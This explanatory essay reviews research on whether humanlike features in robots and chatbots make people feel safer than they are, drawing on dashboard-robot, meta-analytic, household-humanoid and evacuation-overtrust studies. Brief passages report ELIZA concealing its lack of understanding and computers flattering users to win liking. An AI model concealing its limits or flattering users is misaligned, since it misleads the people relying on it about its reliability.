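# Humanlike Design in Robots and Chatbots, and Whether It Hides Their Risks

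## What it means for humanlike design to mask a risk

Humanlike design gives a machine features that encourage people to see it as somewhat like a person, such as a face or body on a robot, or a voice, a first name or the word "I" in a chatbot. Designers use these features to make machines easier to understand and more pleasant to use. Critics argue that the same features make people feel safer than they are. That argument involves both how dangerous a machine is and how dangerous it seems, and a humanlike feature can change either one without changing the other.

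In *A Social Approach for Autonomous Vehicles*, Kumaran, Bechor and Erel (2024) put a small robot on the dashboard of an ordinary Hyundai and told participants that the car could drive itself. They had fixed 3D-printed imitations of laser sensors to the roof, stuck warning labels on the doors and left the engine running in a university car park. Each of the 40 participants sat in the passenger seat for about two minutes and considered whether to go for a drive that would end on a nearby highway. The robot had no face and could make only two kinds of movement. For half of the participants, it turned to them and nodded, swung left and right as if scanning the road, then turned back and nodded again. For the other half, it stayed still, at an angle that hid everything except its base.

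Of the 20 people who saw the robot move, 13 used the word "safe" to describe the experience, and none said "unsafe". Of the other 20, none said "safe" and six said "unsafe". The first group also gave higher ratings on two trust questionnaires. One passenger said the robot "was aware of the space around us", but a research assistant was triggering its movements by remote control. The robot neither sensed the road nor steered, so any danger on the highway would have been the same for both groups.

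This is a small study in which nobody went for a drive, and counting who says "safe" is a crude measure. The groups also differed in movement, friendliness and apparent attention to the road, and Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of friendliness and apparent attention. They also want later studies to check that such a robot does not lead to overtrust, meaning reliance beyond what a machine's reliability warrants. But *Can Autonomous Vehicles Be Safe and Trustworthy?* found a similar result in an experiment with 89 people. Passengers judged an artificial driving agent safer when it looked human and acted with more autonomy.

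### Design, attribution and trust

Researchers often use "anthropomorphic" both for a robot that looks human and for the person who treats it as human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish these two meanings. In their account, humanlikeness is the degree to which a product includes elements that designers intended to mimic human characteristics. Anthropomorphism is the process by which an observer attributes human properties or mental states to something that is not human. They imagine a robot with humanlike eyes that moves away when a person approaches. One observer may conclude that the robot is frightened, another that it is politely making room. A robot designer may attribute nothing human to it, knowing that the eyes are there to put people at ease.

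The dashboard robot is the opposite case. It has almost no humanlike parts, yet one passenger took it for "some kind of a driver". This difference between design and attribution matters when interpreting studies. An experiment that adds a face to a robot tests a design choice, while a survey that finds people feel safer around robots they consider humanlike tests an attribution, which gives a manufacturer little to act on. Phillips and de Visser complain that the literature blurs the two so thoroughly that it is hard to know which produces the benefits found in meta-analyses of robot studies.

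The part of the definition about intention doesn't fully fit chatbots. Developers choose a chatbot's name or voice, but Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?* that humanlike language can also be a by-product of training on text people wrote, which is full of first-hand accounts of human states and experiences. Whether anyone planned a cue probably makes little difference to whether it masks a risk, since the user reads the same sentence either way.

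Perceived safety is also distinct from trust. Perceived safety is how free from danger a person feels when near a machine or using it. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable without being able to monitor the other party. Someone can feel calm beside a slow household robot and still refuse to let it sort their pills. Trust may rest on confidence in a machine's competence (cognitive trust) or on a feeling of warmth and care (affective trust), and only cognitive trust has an obvious connection to how often the machine fails. Actual risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

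### The masking condition

Take a single hazard. Let *r* be the actual risk and *p* the risk a person perceives, both in the same unit, and let Δ stand for the change that a cue brings about. The cue masks the hazard when

Δ*r* − Δ*p* > 0.

In other words, the cue makes people underestimate the risk by more. The numbers in the table are invented. They are harmful events per 1,000 uses, with every event equally severe.

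| Invented case | *r* before → after | *p* before → after | Δ*r* − Δ*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifting robot gets a friendly face | 6 → 6 | 5 → 2 | +3 |
| A health chatbot gets a warmer manner and makes more errors | 6 → 10 | 5 → 5 | +4 |
| A lifting robot gets jittery, nervous-looking movements | 6 → 6 | 5 → 8 | −3 |
| A self-driving car gets a courteous voice, and the rider was already too afraid of it | 2 → 2 | 10 → 6 | +4 |

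The first row shows the usual picture of masking and matches the dashboard experiment, in which the hazard stays the same but people fear it less. In the second row, users are no less afraid, but the machine gets worse and they fail to notice. This is the worry about training language models for warmth. A study that looked only for a drop in perceived risk would miss this case.

In the third row, the design acts as a warning. Kumaran and colleagues found an example by accident when they needed a neutral comparison for their robot. They first tried random movements, but pilot participants saw an anxious driver who was not watching the road. A motionless robot was no better, because it seemed like an unsociable driver when it faced forward and an inattentive one when it faced anywhere else. These participants were all anthropomorphizing the robot, but they saw a driver they did not like, so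 seeing a machine as human does not by itself make it seem safe.

The fourth row shows a limit of the condition, which takes account of changes but not of where a person started. The rider overestimated the danger by eight events per 1,000 uses at first and by four at the end. By the formula, the voice masks the hazard, even though the rider's view has become more accurate. Real cases of this kind may be common. In the World Economic Forum's *People want self-driving cars to share their personality* (2019), X. Jessie Yang, an engineer at the University of Michigan, says that people will not use even a very reliable vehicle if they do not perceive it as safe.

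Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how reliable it is. Too much trust leads people to follow bad advice or stand too close to a robot, and too little leads them to refuse useful help. Well-calibrated trust is also higher for tasks the machine does well than for tasks it does badly. A friendly face is poorly suited to calibrating trust because it is equally friendly on every task. It may bring a timid user's trust closer to the right level while leading a confident user to trust the machine too much, and an average over both users would hide the harm.

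The restriction to one hazard has a similar reason. A robot's soft voice might make a person think a collision is less likely without changing how likely they think the robot is to record their conversations. Adding the two estimates would give a number that doesn't describe either one.

### Why people respond socially to machines

This matters because people seem to need very little imitation of a human before they react to a machine as if it were one. The classic demonstration is ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, written sixty years ago by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained that the program scanned a sentence for keywords, cut the sentence into pieces around the highest-ranking one, and put some of the pieces back together with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program could match the pattern "you …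 me", keep whatever stood between the two words, whether "hate" or any other verb, swap the pronouns, and produce "What makes you think I hate you".

ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can respond to news of a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" without appearing ignorant of boats. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Users likewise assumed that the program understood them when it did not, and Weizenbaum reported that some were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He thought the program showed how easily a machine could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgment that deserved belief, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there."

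Weizenbaum's description of ELIZA closely fits the masking condition. He observed that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a system meant for real communication would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the person could correct them. He also proposed experiments that degraded ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never set out to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, which is consistent with this interest in credibility.

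In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves turned such observations into an experimental programme known as "computers are social actors". According to the textbook *A First Look*, they took an established finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again. For example, people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved. Users who received arbitrary compliments from a computer likewise liked it better and rated it more helpful than users who received arbitrary criticism. Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded in *The Media Equation* that dealings with computers and other media are "fundamentally social and natural", that this applies to everyone, and that thinking about it will not make it go away.

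Later studies have weakened the strong version of that conclusion. In a well-known study, *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) found that people judged a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for their opinion of it. Leichtmann and Nitsch tried a conceptual replication with robots in 2020, and their data did not support the hypotheses. Heyselaar (2023) reached the conclusion stated in the paper's title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no effect among adults aged 18 to 29, though older adults still showed it, particularly those between 43 and 51. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that the theory needs expanding because both people and technologies have changed. The response to any given kind of machine might weaken as people become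 familiar with it. If so, results about desktop computers are weak evidence about how people respond to a talking robot or a chatbot that remembers its user.

The best overall check comes from Zhou and colleagues, who gathered 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. People were less generous to the agents, felt less moral obligation towards them, and considered them less competent and less likeable. However, the pooled studies showed no significant difference in trust. The evidence that trust was actually equal was strong for behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, but ambiguous for what people said about their trust. Knowing that a machine is a machine may therefore not protect people, since they can withhold moral regard from it and still rely on it. But because the agents performed as well as the humans,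 equal trust was not an error in these studies, and they don't show what happens when the machine performs worse.

The most widely used explanation of why people anthropomorphize is the three-factor theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. Its first factor is knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they use that knowledge to guess what is going on inside an unfamiliar thing. The review *Anthropomorphizing Technology* divides this knowledge into what a person knows from being human and what they have learned about humans in general. Epley explains in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* that a pair of eyes or a voice can bring it to mind.

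The other two factors are motives. One is the need to predict and master one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people anthropomorphize partly to satisfy this need, because a thing with intentions is easier to anticipate. The other is the need for company. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human if researchers had first made them more aware of their loneliness.

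The interviews suggest that both motives were at work in the parked car. Passengers without the moving robot spoke of uncertainty and of the missing driver, and 17 of those 20 said they felt alone. Passengers with it described company and a sense that someone was watching the road. If the theory is right, a cue should most influence people who are confused by a machine or short of human contact, and some of them will be poorly placed to notice when the machine fails. The theory covers how a cue leads people to attribute a mind to a machine, but it does not predict whether that mind will reassure them. The jittery robot in the pilot study shows that it may not.

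### What safety ratings measure

Much of the evidence on robots comes from questionnaires, above all the Godspeed series. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) presented the series in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* so that robot developers could compare results. It has five scales, one for each concept in the paper's title. Respondents mark a position from 1 to 5 between two opposed words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike".

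The perceived-safety scale has three pairs of terms: anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm and quiescent–surprised. Bartneck and colleagues define perceived safety as a person's perception of danger and their level of comfort, but all three pairs measure the person's own state. This assumes that someone who perceives danger will be tense. There is some support for this assumption: when 16 people watched a robot arm move at three different speeds, faster movement went with more anxiety, agitation and surprise. A faster arm also hits harder, so in that setting people's feelings varied with something that affects the danger.

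The instrument still has weaknesses. A review in HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) found a reliability measure in the original paper but no test of factor structure or validity. Bartneck and colleagues inferred validity from an earlier version of the safety questions, whose scores agreed with physiological signals. The third pair of words in the safety questions also runs in the opposite direction from the first two, with the uneasy word at the high end, which makes coding mistakes easy. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), one miscoded item gave the safety items a reliability coefficient of −0.27, below the customary minimum of 0.7.

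Tension is only part of what people mean by danger. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) showed 340 people videos of robots with humans, including one of a large arm that flips a person upside down and launches them out of a chair. The viewers' answers fell into four groups, covering emotion, physical vulnerability, how menacing the robot seemed, and how alert one would need to be. The groups overlapped heavily, which suggests a single underlying sense of danger, but the 12-item scale built from all four predicted the researchers' data better than the Godspeed perceived-safety items did. A pleasant face could plausibly relax someone who still believes the arm might break their wrist. The Godspeed scale would record that as a gain in perceived safety, even though the person's estimate of the risk had not changed.

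Even a perfect measure of *p* would not measure *r*. Bartneck and colleagues advise using the scores to compare robots, not as absolute values. But a robot that scores half a point calmer than another may be better built, or it may have the same motors and a nicer face, and the ratings would be identical in both cases. Half a point on a five-point scale also does not convert into injuries per 1,000 uses, so the subtraction in the masking condition cannot be done.

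Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can design the study so that the hazard stays fixed, as in the parked car, and then any fall in perceived risk satisfies the condition. Or they can measure the hazard separately, as an error rate or a contact force, and ask people how likely they think that same harm is. Watching what people do also helps, and Bartneck and colleagues themselves consider it much more reliable than asking them. A rating would not show, for example, that someone who said the robot made them nervous still followed it down the wrong corridor.

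## Humanlike bodies and faces on robots

Passengers in the parked car felt safer beside a robot with no face and barely any body, but that study involved only one robot and 40 people. The best general evidence is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), in which Berlin psychologists Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled the results of many experiments. They found that people trust humanlike robots considerably more but do not reliably feel safer around them. This counts against the usual version of the masking argument, in which a friendly face works by making people less afraid.

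### More trust, but not a clear gain in felt safety

According to *Friend or Tool?* (2021), TU Berlin's announcement of the work, the team evaluated more than 4,800 articles and could use 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants. The humanlike element could be part of the robot's appearance, movement or way of communicating, or just the description people received of it. The studies' 187 effect sizes averaged d = 0.50, a medium effect in favour of humanlike design.

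| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Chance that the humanlike robot gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.50 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.73 | 70% |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.65 | 68% |
| Likeability | 0.61 | 67% |
| Perceived safety | 0.17 | 55% |

The last column converts *d* into the probability that a randomly chosen person who met the humanlike robot gave a higher score than a randomly chosen person who met the plainer one. Assuming scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, this probability is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 55% for perceived safety is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

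The meta-analysis leaves open whether humanlike robots feel safer to people. The confidence interval for perceived safety runs from −0.13 to 0.47, so humanlike design could make people slightly more uneasy, or it could calm them almost as much as it improves the average outcome.

Poor measurement might account for part of the gap between trust and perceived safety. Random error in a questionnaire reduces the measured effect to roughly the true effect times the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For a true effect of 0.73 to show up as 0.17, the reliability would have to be about 0.05, which is too low for a publishable scale. But if the true safety effect is near the top of its interval, a reliability of about 0.4 would be enough. That is low but possible, given the problems with the Godspeed safety items.

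The two kinds of question may also concern different hazards. Questions about feeling calm or anxious are mostly about the danger of standing next to a robot's arm, while questions about trust are more about the danger of depending on a robot that fails to notice that a child has left the room. A pleasant face might persuade someone that a robot is competent without persuading them that its arm is safe to stand near.

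On this reading, masking is more likely when people rely on a robot than when they merely stand beside it. TU Berlin reports that the meta-analysis found no evidence that humanlike design improved performance on joint tasks either, though people saw humanlike robots as more intelligent and trustworthy. That combination could lead to overtrust, at least among users who were not too wary to begin with.

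Even so, a higher trust rating doesn't always lead to more reliance. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants received advice from an agent presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human. Participants tended to report more trust when the agent seemed more human, but whether they actually trusted its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. They could judge the advice, which people often can't do with a new robot, and the agents had no physical bodies. The result is still a reason not to treat 0.73 as a measure of what people will do.

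### Social robots and industrial robots

The average of 0.50 is a poor guide to any particular robot because results vary widely between studies. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that the benefits depended heavily on circumstances, above all on what the robot was for. Humanlike design had consistently positive effects with social robots, which act as partners in care or education. The results were mixed for robots that people use as tools in service work and industry, where safety and joint performance matter most.

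Earlier experiments by the same researchers found that people sometimes considered a humanlike industrial robot less reliable. Roesler's explanation, in the TU Berlin announcement, is that human features can "disguise the utilitarian character of robots" and so reduce trust.

This is the opposite of masking, at least for a robot whose reliability has not changed. But the face also raises the actual risk of injury if workers look at the eyes when they should be watching the gripper. The researchers think that human features work best when they serve the task, such as eye movements that signal what the robot is processing. These could reduce the risk of a collision by helping a worker predict the robot's next movement. A user who sees only a photograph, however, cannot tell whether a robot's eyes are functional or decorative.

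Marketing researchers have also found that the effect of humanlikeness depends on the robot's job. Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, combined 108 samples totalling 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, including chatbots. They measured how humanlike customers perceived a robot to be, so their results are more about people's perceptions than about robot design. Whether seeing a robot as humanlike made customers want to use it depended on the type of robot and the type of service. The perception seemed to work largely by affecting how intelligent and useful customers judged the robot to be, with less evidence that it worked by building rapport. The paper also cites an older finding that people prefer humanlike robots in social roles and machinelike ones in investigative roles, such as lab assistant.

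Later meta-analyses have mostly studied related questions. *From Tools to Agents*, which covers more than 119,000 people, includes human likeness among the characteristics that influence whether people accept artificial intelligence. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, examines how making oneself vulnerable to a robot affects trust in it. The newest, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, by Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), accounts for the task's risk but compares machines with human staff, not humanlike machines with plainer ones. None of the three directly updates the 2021 estimate for perceived safety, which does not cover the past five years of robots.

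That estimate is also limited because Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch excluded studies of the uncanny valley, the proposed drop in how favorably people react to robots that look almost human. The exclusion was defensible because those studies address a different question, but it removed some of the evidence most likely to show that human likeness alarms people.

### When human likeness raises alarm

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. He drew a graph with a robot's human likeness along the bottom and people's affinity for it up the side. The curve rises from industrial arms to robots with a recognisable head and limbs, drops sharply when the robot looks almost human, and climbs again as it becomes indistinguishable from a person. Mori expected movement to make the drop steeper. He had no data and based the graph on his own experience and conjecture.

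*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, is the most direct test for robots. They collected 49 studies, with 3,556 participants, that had used the Godspeed scales to measure both human likeness and likeability. The studies provided 131 average ratings of real robots, seen in person or in photographs and videos. They then fitted a curve flexible enough to show Mori's rise, fall and second rise if the data contained them.

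As Mori predicted, people liked robots better as human likeness increased from low to moderate, and the curve then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. Liking did not fall after that, but hardly any robots were at the point where Mori expected it to. The median rating for human likeness was 2.61 out of 5, and almost no averages were above 3.5. A third of the ratings concerned a single model, NAO, which is small and looks like a toy. Mara and colleagues conclude that the uncanny valley can be neither confirmed nor rejected on this evidence. For now, they do reject Mori's idea that movement changes the curve. Moving robots seemed more human but produced no sign of a different curve, although only 19 of the results came from static robots.

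Perceived human likeness accounted for only about 5% of the variation in likeability between samples. The typical sample had 21 people, and most samples consisted of students or university staff. Likeability is also different from perceived safety, since a person can like a robot and still not want it nearby.

Research on trust is just as inconsistent. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that measured both uncanniness and trust or something close to it, such as credibility or willingness to follow advice. Many found that uncanniness undermined trust, while others found no significant effect. This is partly because the effect is hard to test properly. Methodologists want at least three levels of human likeness, and some want five, with independent ratings of how human each one looks and a direct measure of eeriness. Without these, an experimenter may show people a face that is creepy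 because it looks ill or dead, and attribute their reaction to its being nearly human. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) could include only 72 of the 468 studies they considered, and they note that researchers agree on neither the theory nor the methods.

The choice of measures is an even bigger limitation for the question of masking. Most of the 53 studies measured eeriness or creepiness, and only five measured a sense of threat in any form. This literature therefore provides much more evidence on whether people find a robot creepy than on whether they expect it to hurt them.

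One of those five measured a threat to human identity, which is a separate explanation for why people may recoil from humanlike machines. According to this explanation, often called the threat to human distinctiveness, people value the boundary between humans and machines, and a robot that resembles them too closely seems to erode it. Blut and colleagues quote a prediction by Martin Mende and co-authors that customers facing more humanlike robots will have "feelings of eeriness and a threat to their human identity". A robot could pose this threat without looking defective, and a flawless android might be worse than a clumsy one because it would leave less to distinguish humans from machines.

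Both reactions could make people keep their distance, offsetting some of the reassurance that a humanlike design provides. If some robots in a meta-analysis soothe people and others disturb them, the average effect on perceived safety will be near zero even though people react to both kinds. This might partly explain why the figure is only 0.17, although excluding uncanny-valley studies should have limited this cancelling.

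Eeriness is a poor warning of physical danger, though. An android with rubbery skin and weak motors may disturb people more than a smooth white robot that could break a finger. Fear of losing human uniqueness has even less to do with the risk of injury. If such feelings keep someone away from a dangerous machine, it is by coincidence.

### Pictured robots and robots in the room

In 42 of the 53 studies in the review by Alipour and colleagues, participants only judged pictures, videos or transcripts. Only seven used a physical robot. This is understandable, because humanoid robots are expensive and break down, while a photograph can be shown to hundreds of people in an afternoon. Whether the lack of a physical robot matters depends on what the researcher wants to know.

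Esterwood, Guan and colleagues' *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 34 studies that compared the same kind of robot in the room and on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human the robot seemed, how much it felt like a social being that was really there, or how engaged people were with it. The correlation between the type of presentation and perceived human likeness was −0.01, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.15, so a large average difference in perceived human likeness seems unlikely.

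The evidence for the other two outcomes is weaker than the headline suggests. The interval runs from −0.41 to 0.16 for social presence and from about −0.4 to 0.04 for engagement, so substantial differences remain possible. Each estimate rests on only nine comparisons with inconsistent results. Esterwood and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and co-authors reached a partly different conclusion. It found that physical robots had stronger effects on objectively measured outcomes, such as behaviour, but not on questionnaire answers.

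None of the three outcomes is perceived safety, for which presence is likely to matter more because a robot in a video cannot hurt the viewer. A viewer can rate the robot's face and voice in much the same way as someone in the room, but has to imagine its weight, its noise and how quickly its arm could reach them. Pictures may therefore be adequate for studying whether a face makes a robot seem human, but they are a bad way to find out whether people would feel safe beside it. The parked car was more realistic in this respect, although it was not driven on a road.

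### Household humanoids

The question has become more practical now that companies are marketing adult-sized humanoids for the home. The most relevant trust experiments are in *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (2025). Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked people how far they would trust a household robot to look after objects such as clothing and valuables, information such as passwords and credit card numbers, and living beings such as pets and children. An error in any of these tasks could do real damage.

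According to The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?*, a news report on the study, participants saw three humanoid robots, presented as male, female or gender-neutral, and one non-humanoid robot with mechanical appendages. They trusted the non-humanoid robot less across all the caregiving tasks, but the humanoid robots' gender presentation made no difference to trust.

The password result is the most revealing because hands don't help a robot keep a password secret, whereas someone might sensibly prefer a robot with two arms and hands for lifting a toddler out of a bath. Holbrook and colleagues see the lower trust with passwords as a sign that people took a less human body to mean a less intelligent, likeable or living machine, and were not simply inferring physical limitations from the design. The Debrief reports that trust with children and elderly people depended more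 on how likeable and alive the robot seemed than on how intelligent it seemed, though a robot's apparent warmth has no obvious connection to whether it will drop someone.

This is probably the best evidence that a humanlike body could mask a risk, but it has limits. The study used only one non-humanoid robot, so some peculiarity of that machine might have put people off. Participants also only said what they would entrust to a robot, which is easier than handing over an actual baby. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Krishnamurthy, 2021), an earlier dissertation by one of the same researchers, describes related experiments. People watched online videos of robots that introduced themselves as household caretakers and talked briefly about their capabilities, so viewers had the robots' own claims but no record of their performance.

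A second group of researchers made a different comparison and got nearly the opposite result. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025) showed 76 people AI-generated images of a humanoid helping older adults with eight household tasks. Next to each was a machine built only for that task, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a stairlift or a motorised wheelchair. In the first study, 40 people chose which they would rather have at home. In the second, 36 people also rated how safe they would feel.

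| Task | Preferred humanoid (of 40) | Preferred special-purpose robot (of 40) | Felt safer with (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | No clear difference |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | No clear difference |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | Special-purpose |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | Special-purpose |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | Special-purpose |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | No clear difference |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | Special-purpose |
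| Laundry | 16 | 12 | Special-purpose |

The remaining participants in the first study accepted either both robots or neither. People did not consider the humanoid safer, more reliable or more comfortable to be around for any task.

The two sets of results may differ because the humanoid was compared with different kinds of machine. The non-humanoid in the Holbrook experiments was an unfamiliar general household robot, so people had little except its appearance to judge it by. Radka and colleagues mostly offered familiar devices whose purpose is visible in their shape, such as a stairlift, which has a seat and runs on a rail. A humanlike body probably influences trust most when people have no better information, and much less when they can see how a machine does its job. This is a guess from two studies that used different robots, images and questions, but it fits the wider finding that human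 features help less on robots that people regard as tools.

In the second study, as in the first, more people preferred the humanoid for laundry, yet they felt safer with the special-purpose machine. The difference in how safe they felt could be due to chance, because the study made many comparisons among 36 people. If it is real, people were willing to choose the robot they felt less safe around because they thought it would be more useful, so an owner could bring a hazardous machine home even without a false sense of safety.

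The safety ratings are also hard to interpret because Radka and colleagues told participants that they could assume both kinds of robot were "extensively tested" and "approved by the FDA", the US regulator of medical devices. Several people gave this as their reason for feeling safe. The humanoid's median safety ratings were positive for every task except stairs, but it's impossible to know how much of that came from its appearance and how much from the fictional testing and approval, which may well reassure people more than a face does.

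Participants in the second study then saw nine real humanoids standing against a white background and were asked which they liked least and why. They described some of the robots as threatening, intimidating or "scary to be around", and one person thought the H1 robot had an aggressive stance. They disagreed about human likeness. Some liked Neo, made by 1X Technologies, for being close to human, while others found it creepy for the same reason. Several people disliked the blank black faces, partly because these reminded them of security cameras.

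Later the same participants saw marketing images of Neo, Figure's Figure 02 and Tesla's Optimus doing household chores, and agreed that all three would be safe and reliable. The household setting may not explain the contrast with their earlier answers, because the first question asked for dislikes and the second asked for ratings. Radka and colleagues are doubtful about asking people to imagine such a robot from a picture. At a workshop in 2025 they asked six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, and all six said no.

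### Falls, weight, grip and remote control

None of these household studies counted falls, crushed fingers or dropped objects, so they don't measure *r*, the actual risk. But basic mechanics shows which hazards come with the humanoid shape, and some are considerable.

A hypothetical adult-sized humanoid robot might stand 1.7 metres tall and weigh 50 kilograms. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases *mgh* = 50 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 390 joules. A 20-kilogram suitcase releases the same amount of energy when it falls two metres.

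The speed of the head is a concern as well. If the robot falls stiffly, like a uniform pole pivoting at its base, the top reaches a speed of

*v* = √(3*g*(*L* − *y*)),

where *L* is the robot's height and *y* is how far the top still is from the floor. At one metre above the floor, roughly the height of a small child's head, this gives 4.5 metres per second. At floor level it gives about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot that bends its knees or puts out an arm would fall more slowly, and a blow doesn't transfer all of the energy to the person. Still, neither number depends on whether the robot has a kind face.

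Legs also complicate the simplest safety measure, switching the robot off. A robot vacuum cleaner stays where it is when it loses power, but a two-legged robot generally has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall. If it falls on an older person who lives alone, they may not be able to lift it off.

Grip poses a similar dilemma. Fingers that open when the power fails will drop a pan or a person's arm, and fingers that lock will hold on to whatever they have caught, so neither choice is safe for every task. A hand strong enough to support an adult on the stairs is also strong enough to injure one. A hand that folds T-shirts can be much weaker, but a robot that does both tasks has to have the stronger hand all the time.

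Participants in the study by Radka and colleagues raised many of these problems themselves. They worried that a humanoid carrying them upstairs might trip, lean too far back, malfunction or run out of battery. One wrote that they would "absolutely not in a million years want this". The researchers point out that carrying people on stairs was the most speculative use they showed, and that humanoid companies have not explored it. People seem able to see the danger in a humanoid when the task makes it vivid. A robot standing behind them with a basket of laundry could also fall on them, but it is less clear whether they see the danger then.

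Some participants also feared that an outsider might take control of the robot. Remote control can be risky even when a legitimate operator steps in because the robot cannot manage a task. If there is a 0.3-second delay between the operator seeing something and the robot responding, an arm moving at one metre per second travels another 30 centimetres in that time, even if the operator reacts instantly. The operator may also have a poor view of a child approaching from the side. The householder, who came to trust the robot by looking at it, now also has to trust a stranger's skill and the quality of an internet connection.

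These hazards change how the masking condition applies to bodies. In the earlier examples, a friendly face changed how people felt about a robot without changing its motors. Legs, height and strong hands are humanlike cues that also change what the robot can do to someone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wheeled robot causes one injury per 1,000 uses and people estimate the risk correctly. Its two-legged replacement causes five, but people estimate three. They are rightly more afraid than before, but they now underestimate the risk by two injuries per 1,000 uses, so the new body masks some of it.

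The finding that people feel less safe with humanoids therefore doesn't show whether they are frightened enough. To find out, researchers would need injury and near-miss rates for humanoids and for the machines they replace, measured on the same tasks, and people's estimates of those rates.

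## Following robots that make mistakes

Researchers can also judge how much people trust a robot by whether they follow its instructions. In several experiments, people followed robots that had just malfunctioned, gave random advice or asked for something a cautious person would refuse. This is alarming evidence of overtrust, but much weaker evidence that human likeness causes it. Some of the robots barely looked human, and when one team compared a humanoid with a talking box, people followed the box just as often.

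### A guide robot and a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room and then simulated a fire. The robot was brightly coloured and labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). While the volunteers sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off the alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, with white "arms" pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave through the door they had come in by, which had exit signs.

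All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. Georgia Tech reports 42 volunteers in total, which presumably includes those in smaller follow-up tests where the robot made worse mistakes. In one of these tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave through the safe route they had used to come in.

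The finding that all 26 volunteers followed the robot is less conclusive than it seems, because only 13 of them had seen it fail. If one person in seven would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, a group of 13 would still all follow it in about one experiment in seven. The volunteers also had some reason to follow it, since the smoke was in the hallway they had entered by and they might have assumed that the robot knew where the fire was.

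Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, mention this experiment right after warning that the humanlike shape of social robots may lead people to overtrust them. The guide robot is a poor example of that risk, because it looked little like a human apart from its pointing arms. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) report in *Piggybacking Robots* that several volunteers said the illuminated sign made it seem more legitimate. Robinette and colleagues compared good guidance with bad guidance, not more humanlike robots with less humanlike ones, so a flashing arrow might have worked just as well.

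Whether people follow a robot can depend heavily on the circumstances. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of people followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit. The figure fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier and to 45% if a crowd was running the other way. With both, it was below 12%. When a chain of robots pointed the way instead, only 27% followed, even under the best conditions.

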